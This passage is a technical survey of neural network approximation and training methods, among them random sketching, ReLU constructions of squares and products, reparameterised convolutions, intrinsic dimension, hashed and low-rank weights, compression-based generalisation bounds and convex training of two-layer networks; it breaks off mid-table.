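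Rahimi and Recht compared their method with AdaBoost, which chooses features one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. In both methods, each feature tested whether one input exceeded a threshold. On three classification tasks, random features were almost as accurate as AdaBoost's. Rahimi and Recht's method needed more features to reach a given accuracy, but the whole procedure was still between ten and a thousand times faster. Researchers still use the approach. *Random Neural Networks for Rough Volatility*, for example, solves differential equations from finance with random ReLU features.

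### Random sketching and its saturation

Wang, Zeng and Lin (2021), in *Random Sketching for Neural Networks With ReLU*, applied this strategy to networks with one hidden layer. (Di Wang and Shao-Bo Lin are also authors of the component-based scheme.) Their features mark intervals. With $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$, four ReLU neurons can compute the function

$$T(t)=\frac1\tau\big[\sigma(t-a+\tau)-\sigma(t-a)-\sigma(t-b)+\sigma(t-b-\tau)\big].$$

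Each feature is a function of a single number $t$, and its graph is a trapezoid. It equals 1 between $a$ and $b$, slopes down to 0 over a distance $\tau$ on either side, and is 0 elsewhere. For an input $x$ with several coordinates, the method sets $t=\xi\cdot x$, where $\xi$ is a unit vector, so the feature is nonzero only in a slab of the input space perpendicular to $\xi$. Random sketching draws the directions $\xi$ and the endpoints $a$ and $b$ at random, then finds the output weights by least squares.

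Wang, Zeng and Lin proved that random sketching is almost optimal for shallow networks. However, it suffers from saturation. According to Wang and colleagues, it learns targets with first-order smoothness well but learns no faster when the target is smoother than that. When $\tau$ is small, a weighted sum of trapezoids is nearly a step function. If the target is $f(t)=t$ on an interval of length one, a step function with $n$ equal steps is off by up to $1/(2n)$, so ten steps give an error of 0.05 and a hundred give 0.005. The error shrinks no faster than this even though a straight line has derivatives of every order.

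They attribute this to a lack of depth. Yarotsky (2016) proved in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* that a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers $L$ (including input and output) needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/(2(L-2))}$ neurons to approximate any curved, twice-differentiable function to within $\varepsilon$. For one hidden layer ($L=3$) and an error of one in a million, that is about 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants. Networks that can grow deeper need far fewer, at least for simple curves such as $t^2$.

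### Squares and products from ReLU neurons

Yarotsky builds the square from a "tooth" function $g$, which is $2t$ for $t$ up to $1/2$ and $2(1-t)$ from there to 1. Applying $g$ repeatedly produces a sawtooth, and each application doubles the number of teeth. Let $g_i$ be the result of $i$ applications. The approximation to $t^2$ is

$$q_m(t)=t-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{g_i(t)}{4^i}.$$

At $t=0.3$, the first three sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which give

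$$\begin{aligned}
q_1&=0.3-0.6/4=0.15,\\
q_2&=0.15-0.8/16=0.10,\\
q_3&=0.10-0.4/64=0.09375.
\end{aligned}$$

The true square is 0.09, and a fourth step gives 0.090625.

The function $q_m$ joins evenly spaced points on the curve $t^2$ with $2^m$ straight lines. At its midpoint, a line between two points a horizontal distance $h$ apart lies exactly $h^2/4$ above the curve, wherever the points are. When we halve every interval, we can therefore correct all the midpoints at once by subtracting a sawtooth with identical teeth. The error of $q_m$ is at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. For $m=9$, the graph has 512 segments and the error is below one millionth. A network with a single hidden layer would need roughly one neuron per segment, whereas *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that about eleven layers of at most five neurons are enough.

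The formula is valid only between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues apply it to numbers between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, but at $t=-0.3$ it gives $-0.3$ instead of $0.09$. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) avoids this problem by using $|t|$ in place of $t$, which takes two extra ReLU neurons. Yarotsky also divides the inputs by twice their largest possible size, which keeps sums of two numbers within the valid range.

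Products follow from squares, because

$$t_1t_2=\tfrac12\big[(t_1+t_2)^2-t_1^2-t_2^2\big].$$

With $m=3$, the network computes $0.3\times0.4$ as 0.11875 instead of 0.12. It builds longer products one factor at a time, so a product of $J$ factors takes about $m(J-1)$ layers.

### From one input to many

Component-based sketching uses these parts to replace the steps with polynomials. Wang and colleagues divide the range from $-1/2$ to $1/2$ into $n$ equal intervals. For each interval $k$ and each power $j$ from 0 to $J-1$, they define the feature

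$$\phi_{jk}(t)\approx T_k(t)\,t^j,$$

where $T_k$ is the trapezoid for that interval and the product component does the multiplication. A weighted sum of these features is then, almost everywhere, a separate polynomial of degree $J-1$ on each interval. If $J=1$, only the trapezoids remain and the network is shallow.

Adding higher powers quickly improves the fit to a smooth curve. Taylor's theorem bounds the error on an interval of length $1/n$ by the largest value of the $J$-th derivative times $n^{-J}/J!$. For the target $e^t$ and ten intervals, the bound is 0.16 with constants, 0.008 with straight lines and 0.0003 with quadratics.

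For a target with $d$ inputs, the scheme chooses $N$ directions $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ and applies the same one-dimensional features to each projection $\xi_\ell\cdot x$. Functions that vary in only one direction can add up to functions that don't. With $\xi_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $\xi_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, for example,

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\big[(\xi_1\cdot x)^2-(\xi_2\cdot x)^2\big].$$

Random directions can cluster and leave gaps, so the scheme spreads the directions $\xi_i$ evenly over the unit sphere by minimising their Riesz energy, $\sum_{i\ne j}|\xi_i-\xi_j|^{-\mu}$, as if they were charges repelling one another. Fang, Lin and Xu used such points for shallow networks in *Learning through deterministic assignment of hidden parameters* (2018). An exact minimum is hard to find, but a standard procedure that divides the sphere into regions of equal area approximates it in about $N\log N$ operations.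 *Divergence-free Linearized Neural Networks* (2026) instead starts from random points and moves them apart with an optimiser.

Evenly spaced directions can still produce redundant features. On a circle, an even number of equally spaced directions form opposite pairs, and opposite directions give the same feature up to sign, so half the features add nothing. *Optimal Neural Network Approximation via Empirical Least Squares with Deterministic Samples* (Liu, Mao and Xu, 2026) uses a related method that requires each point to be well separated from both the other points and their opposites.

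The complete model is

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}u_\ell(\xi_\ell\cdot x),\qquad u_\ell(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}a_{\ell kj}\,\phi_{jk}(t),$$

and only the $JnN$ coefficients $a_{\ell kj}$ depend on the training outputs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Rescale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius $1/2$, and let $M$ be the largest absolute value among the training outputs.
2. Build the product component, the trapezoids and the $N$ directions.
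3. Compute all $JnN$ features for every training example.
4. Find the coefficients with the smallest average squared error on the training data.
5. For a new input, compute $f(x)$, and replace any value beyond $\pm M$ with $M$ or $-M$.

| Setting | What it controls | How to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of intervals in each direction | By error on held-out data |
| $N$ | Number of directions | In proportion to $n^{d-1}$ |
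| $J$ | Number of powers on each interval, and so the highest usable order of smoothness | Rarely above 5 in practice |
| $m$ | Accuracy of the squares and products | Of order $\log n$, or larger |
| $\tau$ | Width of the trapezoids' sloping sides | Very small |

The main choice is $n$, because it also sets $N$ and so controls the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. To choose $n$, Wang and colleagues split the data in two, fit the model on one part for every whole number $n$ from 1 to about $|D|^{1/(2d-1)}$, and keep the model with the lowest error on the other part. With three inputs and 2,000 examples, this takes only five fits for each value of $J$.

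The theory requires $\tau$ to be at most $n^{-4J-1}$. With ten intervals and $J=3$, this limit is $10^{-13}$, so the sides of the trapezoid have a slope of at least $10^{13}$, which is difficult to handle in ordinary computer arithmetic. The researchers used values from 0.001 to 0.5 in their experiments.

### What the theorems guarantee

For the approximation theorem, write the target's smoothness as

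$$s=r+\frac{d-1}{2}.$$

If $J\ge r$ and the other settings are as described, some choice of coefficients approximates the target with a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times $n^{-s}$. Features along a single direction would give a rate of only $n^{-r}$. The extra $(d-1)/2$ in the exponent comes from Petrushev's 1998 theorem about sums over many directions.

Since $N$ is proportional to $n^{d-1}$, the number of features is of order $n^d$. The error falls as the number of features to the power $-s/d$, the same rate as for the small deep networks in the classical argument. Wang and colleagues conclude that making the problem linear loses essentially no expressive power. This is right for smooth targets and networks of moderate depth. For networks whose depth grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, Yarotsky proved that no fixed architecture can beat this rate by more than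 logarithmic factors. For networks of unlimited depth, however, his lower bound on the number of weights is only about the square root of the number this rate implies, so it does not rule out trained networks doing better.

The second theorem concerns generalisation. It assumes that the outputs are bounded and that the inputs aren't too concentrated in any one place, which holds if their distribution has a bounded density. The expected squared distance between the fitted function and the true one is then at most

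$$c_1\,\frac{Jn^d\log|D|}{|D|}+c_2\,n^{-2s},$$

where the first term is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. Apart from the logarithm, they balance when $n$ is of order $|D|^{1/(2s+d)}$, and the total is then of order

$$|D|^{-2s/(2s+d)}\log|D|.$$

This is the optimal rate from the classical argument for small networks, up to the logarithm. A third theorem shows that choosing $n$ on held-out data gives the same rate. The user therefore doesn't need to know $s$, only to make $J$ large enough.

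Suppose the target has three inputs and four derivatives, so $s=4$ and $r=3$. With $J=3$, the squared error falls as $|D|^{-8/11}$. With $J=1$, the scheme can use only two of the derivatives ($r=1$), and the error falls as $|D|^{-4/7}$. Ignoring constants, the higher powers make the error about 3 times smaller with 2,000 examples and about 9 times smaller with a million. The best number of features for a million examples would be only about 130.

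Greater depth isn't the only way to raise the saturation limit. Liu and colleagues keep one hidden layer but raise the output of each ReLU neuron to a power $k$. They fix evenly spread inner weights and find the output weights by least squares, using exact values of the target at evenly spread points. The number of points only has to be proportional to the number of features. They prove that this reaches the optimal approximation rate for smoothness up to

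$$\frac{d+2k+1}{2}.$$

Ordinary ReLU neurons have $k=1$, for which the limit is $(d+3)/2$. The limit for trapezoids is $(d+1)/2$, one lower, because steps follow a curve less closely than straight lines do. Building steps from ReLU neurons therefore causes part of the saturation of random sketching. Liu and colleagues also require $k>(d-1)/2$, so their theorem covers ordinary ReLU neurons only for one or two inputs. For ten inputs, $k$ must be at least 5.

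### How fixing the features removes the conflict

The features of all training examples form a matrix $Z$, with one row per example, and the coefficients form a vector $a$. Training then minimises $\|Za-y\|^2$, which is convex in $a$, so every local minimum is global. In Safran and Shamir's toy problem, gradient descent needed spare neurons because it had to find the inner weights. Here the features are fixed, so only the coefficients must be found, which takes at most about $(JnN)^3$ operations. With 1,000 features that is a billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

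Training no longer requires more parameters than examples, so the number of features can be chosen to give the best generalisation. Wang and colleagues search for $n$ over a range that limits the number of features to about $J|D|^{d/(2d-1)}$. For three inputs and a million examples, this limit is about 4,000 times $J$, far below the number of examples.

The optimiser conflict also disappears if the data determines the fitted function, because any optimiser that runs to convergence then reaches the same predictions. The coefficients are not unique, because the $n$ trapezoids in each of the $N$ directions add up to 1 at almost every input, so every direction can represent a constant. Optimisers can divide a constant among the directions differently, but this changes the predictions only in the narrow strips where trapezoids overlap. The redundancy can still cause numerical trouble, which is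 a reason to use a least-squares solver that tolerates it.

If there are more features than examples, the data generally no longer determines the predictions, so the choice of solver matters, as it does for any overparameterised linear model. Wang and colleagues searched over settings with up to 5 powers, 10 intervals and 400 directions, which gives as many as 20,000 features for 2,000 training examples. The theorems do not cover settings of that size, and convexity alone would not ensure that the resulting models generalise.

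Evenly spread features also rule out the worst solutions available to a large network. Lin and colleagues built a bad interpolating network from very narrow spikes at the training inputs. Liu and colleagues prove a Bernstein inequality for their features, which limits how rapidly a function built from them can vary relative to its overall size. The limit depends on the spacing of the fixed inner weights. A function that is close to the target at enough evenly spread points therefore can't be far from it in between. The inequality also implies that if the error of such a method falls at the rate typical of smoothness $r$, the target must have almost that much smoothness, so no choice of coefficients can achieve a high rate for a rough target.

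### What the network contributes

Raising $m$ makes the squares and products more accurate without adding coefficients to fit, and Wang and colleagues recommend making it "sufficiently large". As $m$ grows, each feature approaches $T_k(t)\,t^j$, and as $\tau$ shrinks, the trapezoid approaches a function that is 1 inside its interval and 0 outside. In these limits, the method becomes least-squares regression with ordinary local polynomials along fixed directions.

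A computer can calculate $t^j$ by direct multiplication, with fewer operations and less error than a deep stack of ReLU layers. The theorems would still hold with direct multiplication, because their proof first approximates the target with local Taylor polynomials, then replaces each product with its ReLU version and adds the resulting error to the total. Choosing $m$ of order $\log n$ keeps that error small enough not to affect the rate, and exact multiplication would remove it.

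Wang and colleagues therefore show that a deep ReLU network can represent this kind of regression, which is a result about expressive power, but the network doesn't improve the fit. They say their generalisation theorem demonstrates the power of depth, but the comparison behind this claim is between $J=1$ and larger values of $J$, that is, between constants and higher-degree polynomials on each interval. Depth matters here only because a ReLU network needs many layers to multiply accurately.

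Yarotsky had built networks from local Taylor polynomials on a grid of cubes to show that deep ReLU networks can approximate any smooth function. His construction takes the coefficients from the derivatives of a known target, whereas component-based sketching estimates them from noisy examples and replaces the cubes with slabs along fixed directions. This turns a proof technique into a usable learning method, but one closer to classical regression than to training a deep network. Its good results on small regression tasks are therefore evidence for local polynomials as much as for deep networks.

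Wang and colleagues intend their approach to apply beyond smooth functions. They suggest other combinations of components for images, or for data that lies near a low-dimensional curved surface. A well-chosen component could build in knowledge about the task that ordinary polynomials don't include. However, they develop only the smooth case, where the scheme removes the conflict by not learning the features from data, which is the step that made training hard.

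## Proposals that keep gradient training but constrain the parameters

A less drastic option than fixing the features is to let gradient descent learn every layer but change the numbers it adjusts. In a structured parameterisation, the network's weights are a function $\theta=g(z)$ of other numbers $z$, and training adjusts $z$. By the chain rule, a small gradient step on $z$ changes the weights by about

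$$-\eta\,JJ^\top\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\theta$ with respect to $z$. Every structured parameterisation therefore has the effect of a preconditioner, $JJ^\top$. If $z$ contains more numbers than $\theta$, training can usually still reach every setting of the weights, but by a different path. If $z$ contains fewer, the weights are confined to a smaller set.

Researchers have tried adding parameters to make a small network easier to train, and removing them to make a large network generalise like a small one.

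### Extra parameters during training

The simplest way to add parameters is to replace a weight matrix $W$ with a product $W_2W_1$, with no nonlinearity between the two. After training, we multiply the matrices and keep only the result. If the layer between them is wide enough, the product can equal any $W$, so the network can represent the same functions as before.

*On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) works out how this changes gradient descent when the learning rate is small and the weights start near zero. Suppose $W$ has singular values $\sigma_r$, with singular vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$. For a product of two matrices, the preconditioner multiplies the part of the gradient along $u_rv_s^\top$ by $\sigma_r+\sigma_s$. Training therefore moves faster in directions where $W$ is already large. Those are the directions it has moved in so far, so the paper compares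 the effect to momentum. Muon, by contrast, makes an update about equally strong in every direction.

Whether this speeds up training depends on the loss. Suppose the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have correct outputs 10 and 1, and the loss is a quarter of the fourth power of the error. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the error $\Delta$ in a weight by $1-\eta\Delta^2$. To keep the first weight from diverging, $\eta$ must be below $2/10^2=0.02$. Once the error in the second weight is down to 0.1, each step reduces it by less than 0.02%. With a product of two matrices, the step also scales with the length of the weight vector. When the first weight gets close to 10, the second weight's steps are about ten times longer for the same $\eta$, although $\eta$ may have to be lower to keep the first weight stable. Squared loss gives no such gain, because the largest safe learning rate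 doesn't depend on the size of the error.

The experimental results are consistent with this. On a regression task with 2,565 gas-sensor readings, Arora and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each model. Extra matrices slowed training slightly with squared loss but made it much faster with fourth-power loss. With fourth-power loss, a product of three matrices trained by gradient descent beat a single matrix trained with the adaptive optimisers AdaGrad or AdaDelta. Adam on a single matrix was faster, and Adam on a product was faster still. Too many matrices can stall training, because a product of many small numbers is tiny. With four matrices, training made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and with eight it was still stuck after 100,000. Starting each matrix near the identity solved this.

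These results concern only training loss. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents inserting linear layers as a practical way to train nonlinear networks faster, but faster training alone doesn't resolve either conflict.

*ExpandNets*, by Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann, also measured test accuracy. It addressed the difficulty of training compact networks by expanding them during training. The networks are convolutional, so each layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. One method replaces a 7×7 kernel with three successive 3×3 kernels and extra channels, then combines them into a single kernel after training.

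On CIFAR-10, this expanded a network of about 150,000 weights to 653,000 during training and raised its test accuracy from 78.6% to 80.3%. Expanding only the fully connected layers gave 78.6%, and another way of expanding the convolutions gave 78.5%, so extra linear parameters don't always help. On ImageNet, MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, improved from 66.5% to 69.4%, slightly better than the 69.0% it reached when trained on a larger network's outputs. An expanded MobileNet took 23 seconds per pass over CIFAR-10 instead of 13, but the original network still did worse when Guo and colleagues trained it for the same total time (88.9% against 91.8%), so longer training doesn't explain the gains.

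Expansion also helped when a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong. In a version of the small network with 5×5 kernels, it reduced the test error from 20.9% to 19.4%. The extra parameters could not increase the network's capacity to memorise the wrong labels, because the combined network computes the same set of functions as the small one.

*DO-Conv* (2020), which proposes a similar expansion, objects that ExpandNets had shown an advantage only on compact networks, which are far less accurate than mainstream ones. *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) achieved competitive results with a related idea. During training, each layer adds up the outputs of a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and a branch that passes its input through unchanged. The 1×1 convolution and the unchanged branch can each be written as a 3×3 kernel with zeros around the centre, so all three branches combine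 into one 3×3 kernel after training. The resulting plain network exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet, and was both more accurate and 83% faster than ResNet-50, a standard residual network. Each branch has its own normalisation step during training, so the linear structure may not be the only reason for these results.

The extra branches still add computation during training. *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* (2022) avoids this by building their effect into the optimiser. For example, suppose the kernel is $A+cB$, where $c$ is a fixed number and training adjusts $A$ and $B$. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the whole kernel and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a gradient step changes $A$ by $-\eta G$ and $B$ by $-\eta cG$, so the kernel changes by $-\eta(1+c^2)G$. An optimiser that multiplies the gradient by $1+c^2$ makes the same change to the kernel without needing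 $B$.

In such cases, the extra parameters just implement a different optimiser. This weakens the claim that good training requires large networks. It also supports Peleg and Hein's suggestion that a better optimiser might get the same results from small ones.

### Training in a random subspace

The opposite approach keeps the large network but lets training adjust only a few numbers. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, write the $D$ weights as

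$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random $D\times d$ matrix, and $z$ contains the $d$ numbers to train, all initially zero. They increase $d$ until the network performs well enough, and call that value the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" gives a toy example with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where each group must add up to a given number. This imposes ten conditions, so the solutions form a flat set of dimension 990. A random subspace almost certainly meets this set if it has dimension 10 or more, and almost certainly misses it otherwise. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, however many parameters each group contains.

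For real networks, Li and colleagues count a solution as good enough if it reaches 90% of the performance of a normally trained network.

| Task and network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
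| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

For random labels, the threshold refers to training accuracy. The measure also depends on how well the architecture suits the data. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way increased the number of dimensions the convolutional network needed from 290 to 1,400, while the fully connected network still needed 750.

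Across 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every added parameter therefore adds a dimension to the set of solutions. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason larger networks are easier to train. They warn that the number of dimensions doesn't measure the volume of the solution set, because volumes in spaces of different dimension aren't comparable.

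They also trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the usual way, to see whether a small network could do as well as a large one with the same number of trainable parameters. At most levels of accuracy, the small networks needed more trainable parameters than the large ones. The gap was smaller for convolutional networks, and some small ones needed almost as few as the large ones.

Gradient descent trained the MNIST network with 750 trainable numbers without difficulty, even though there were far more training examples than trainable numbers. This is evidence that reliable training doesn't require more adjustable parameters than examples, but only when the standard of accuracy is low. Matching a well-tuned network completely can take nearly all $D$ dimensions. Subspace training can also be slow. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks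 that solve a differential equation reached the same final loss in a random subspace of only 10 dimensions as when all their weights were trained, but took longer to converge.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest $d$ for which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. This definition doesn't depend on an optimiser, whereas the measured value also depends on whether training finds a solution in the subspace. A drawback is that every bounded set gets the full dimension, because a random lower-dimensional plane always has some chance of missing it. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a high probability instead of certainty for practical use.

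### Shared and low-rank weights

A random matrix $P$ takes a lot of memory. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*, had already used a cheaper scheme, in which connections share weights at random. The weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$V_{ij}=\xi(i,j)\,w_{h(i,j)},$$

where the hash function $h$ assigns each connection to one of $K$ shared weights and $\xi$ gives it a sign of $+1$ or $-1$. A hash function computes these assignments whenever they are needed, so the network doesn't have to store them. This is subspace training with a matrix $P$ that has a single nonzero entry in each row.

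Chen and colleagues started with a network of 1,000 hidden neurons and about 795,000 weights, and reduced the number of free weights in different ways. The table shows the test error on MNIST, in per cent.

| Method | 1/8 of the weights | 1/64 of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed weights | 1.45 | 2.79 |
| Smaller ordinary network | 1.69 | 6.28 |
| Random connections removed | 2.19 | 15.03 |
| Low-rank weights, one factor random and fixed | 1.89 | 28.99 |

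At 1/64 of the weights, hashing beat the smaller network on all eight datasets, but at 1/8 it won on only five. Every method in a column has the same number of free weights, yet errors range from under 3% to 29%, so the kind of constraint matters more than the parameter count.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the number of free weights equal to that of an ordinary network with 50 neurons in each hidden layer, and used hashing to add neurons. With eight times as many connections, the error fell from 3% to 1.61%. They attribute this to greater expressive power, because they had regularised and tuned both networks carefully, but easier training could also explain it, and we can't tell which from test error alone. Either way, a network can gain from being larger without gaining free parameters, which the simple form of the size conflict doesn't allow for. At 1/64 of the weights,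 the hashed network had about 12,400 free weights for 60,000 training images, which is well inside the underparameterised range.

The theory of hashed networks is less complete. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Hashing-Based Neural Nets* (Lin, Song and Yang, 2018) studies a related scheme that replaces $W^\top x$ with $W^\top S^\top Sx$, where $S$ is a fixed random matrix with $s$ rows. Training adjusts only the smaller matrix $SW$. If the inputs lie in a subspace of dimension $k$, the new network can match the original to within $\varepsilon$ when $s$ is of order $k/\varepsilon^2$, times factors that depend on the size of the weights. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $k/\varepsilon^2$ is already 1,000, more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The paper also proves that, for hashed networks with one hidden layer, the loss is strongly convex near the true parameters, so gradient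 descent succeeds from a good enough starting point. Ordinary networks have a similar guarantee, so hashing preserves this property without improving it.

Low-rank methods now use trained factors more often than random ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts an already trained network by keeping each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learning an update,

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer at rank 8, $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, so together they have 16,000 trainable parameters, compared with 1,000,000 for the whole matrix. The layer itself can still have full rank, because only the update is restricted. LoRA is therefore a much weaker constraint than requiring the weights themselves to be low-rank. However, it relies on earlier training to have found a good $W_0$, so it doesn't show that a network can learn from scratch with so few parameters.

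### Guarantees from compression

Training in a small subspace also makes a network easy to describe, so Wilson's bound for compressible models applies. Suppose we can store a trained classifier $h$ in a file of $C$ bits, using a code that we fixed before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E(h)\le E_n(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $E(h)$ and $E_n(h)$ are the error rates on new data and on the $n$ training examples.

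The subspace greatly tightens the bound for the fully connected MNIST network of Li and colleagues. Storing all 199,210 weights at 32 bits each makes the square-root term in the bound about 6.6 for 50,000 examples, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. The subspace version needs only 750 numbers and two random seeds, which reduces the term to 0.41, or to 0.20 if 8 bits per number were enough. For random labels, with 190,000 numbers at 32 bits each, the term is about 6.5, so the bound can separate true labels from random ones.

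The guarantee applies only to the constrained network, which usually fits the training data less well. Increasing $d$ lowers the training error but lengthens the description, so an intermediate $d$ gives the best bound.

Language models need much stronger compression. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds for them by combining both kinds of constraint, a method they call SubLoRA:

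$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

In SubLoRA, training adjusts only the short vector $w$. A fixed random matrix $P$ expands $w$ into the entries of $A$ and $B$, and the product of $A$ and $B$ updates the model's weights. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on how often the model's top prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) is wrong. SubLoRA gave non-vacuous bounds on both this error rate and the model's average loss.

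These bounds treat each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as an example instead. If a document has 1,000 tokens, this multiplies $n$ by 1,000 and divides the square root by about 32, so larger models with less extreme compression can have useful bounds. However, the guarantee now concerns new continuations of the contexts in the training data, which is a weaker form of generalisation than performance on new documents.

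Compression after training has produced weaker guarantees. Magnitude-based pruning sets the smallest weights of a trained network to zero. Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, apply a 2018 theorem to networks pruned in this way. If a compressed network has $q$ parameters with $r$ possible values each, and its outputs stay within a margin $\gamma$ of the original network's outputs, its error on new data is at most

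$$\hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples that the original network fails to classify correctly by at least $\gamma$. Pruned matrices are mostly zeros, but the positions of the remaining weights also need describing. Guha and colleagues handle this by multiplying each pruned matrix on both sides by fixed random matrices. The result is a much smaller dense matrix that still determines the original, so $q$ can be the number of entries in the small matrix.

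On CIFAR-10, their bound is at least $10^7$ times smaller than several well-known older ones, but this reflects how loose the older bounds are more than any benefit of pruning. With 50,000 examples and 256 possible values per parameter, the square root in the bound is below 1 only if the parameter count $q$ is less than about 9,000, ignoring constants. A network with a million weights still has 100,000 after 90% pruning, which makes the square root about 3.3. Sketching can't help much, because the small matrix needs about as many entries as there are remaining weights. Such bounds therefore remain vacuous for pruned networks of ordinary size.

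The proof also assumes that the trained weights behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. This may describe a histogram of the weights well enough, but a trained network is useful because of the relationships between its weights. Independent draws would have no such relationships, and so would contain nothing learned from the data.

### Fixed gates and convex training

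Another constraint makes the training problem convex while still training most of the parameters. A ReLU neuron is a linear function multiplied by a gate that is either 0 or 1, and both depend on the same weights. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, give them separate weights:

$$\mathbf 1[u\cdot x\ge0]\;(w\cdot x).$$

Gradient descent can't train the gate's weights $u$, because a small change in $u$ almost never changes whether the gate is open or closed for any training example. Fiat and colleagues therefore draw $u$ at random and train only the other weights, $w$. A network with one hidden layer of such neurons is linear in its trainable weights, so training is convex for any convex loss, as it is with random features.

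With fixed gates, each neuron has $d$ trainable weights, where $d$ is the number of inputs, instead of the one it has in a random-feature model. For examples spread uniformly over a sphere, Fiat and colleagues prove that about $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit $n$ examples exactly, up to logarithmic factors, as long as $n$ is between $d$ and a constant times $d^2$. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, that is around 50 neurons, while a random-feature model would need about 50,000. Gradient descent provably finds the fit. The network has about as many parameters as examples, which is nearly the minimum for fitting arbitrary labels, and it is far narrower than the convergence proofs for ReLU networks require.

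The random gates determine where the network can switch from one linear function to another, so the network still lacks part of feature learning. Fiat and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks sometimes find better solutions because the gate and the linear part share weights.

In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen showed that training an ordinary two-layer ReLU network can be made convex without giving up any gates. On $n$ training examples, a neuron's gate produces a pattern of zeros and ones, and only finitely many patterns are possible. Let $D_1,\dots,D_P$ be diagonal matrices with these patterns on their diagonals, and let $X$ contain the training inputs as rows. With squared loss and a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the squared weights, training is equivalent to

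$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\;\frac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i)-y\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big),$$

subject to the condition that $v_i$ and $w_i$ actually produce pattern $i$. Within a pattern, every neuron is linear, so neurons with positive output weights combine into $v_i$ and those with negative output weights into $w_i$. The penalty favours solutions that use few patterns, and hence few neurons.

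The drawback is the number of patterns, which for inputs in general position is

$$P=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

With 100 examples, there are 200 patterns if each example has two inputs but nearly 4 trillion if each has ten, so in practice the method has to use a random sample of patterns. If we also drop the condition on $v_i$ and $w_i$, the model becomes a network with fixed random gates, much like the one Fiat and colleagues proposed.

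The equivalence also requires the network to have at least as many neurons as the convex solution uses, which can be about as many as there are training examples. It therefore shows that training sufficiently wide two-layer networks is tractable when the inputs have few dimensions, but it doesn't provide a way to train narrower ones.

### Sketching the data

Another approach constrains the data instead of the parameters. In the linear double-descent example, the minimum-norm solution had a high test error when the number of parameters $p$ was close to the number of examples $n$. Sketching the data moves the model away from this peak by replacing the $n$ examples with $m$ linear combinations of them. To do this, it multiplies the training inputs and outputs by an $m\times n$ matrix with orthonormal rows, chosen independently of the data. The simplest case is keeping a random subset of the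 examples.

For independent standard normal inputs, the mixtures have the same distribution as $m$ ordinary examples, so the earlier formulas apply with $m$ in place of $n$. With $n=100$ and a squared signal length of $10s^2$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance, the results are:

| Parameters $p$ | Error with all 100 examples | Best sketch size $m$ | Error with that sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $10s^2$ | 61 | $5.4s^2$ |
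| 110 | $12s^2$ | 74 | $5.4s^2$ |

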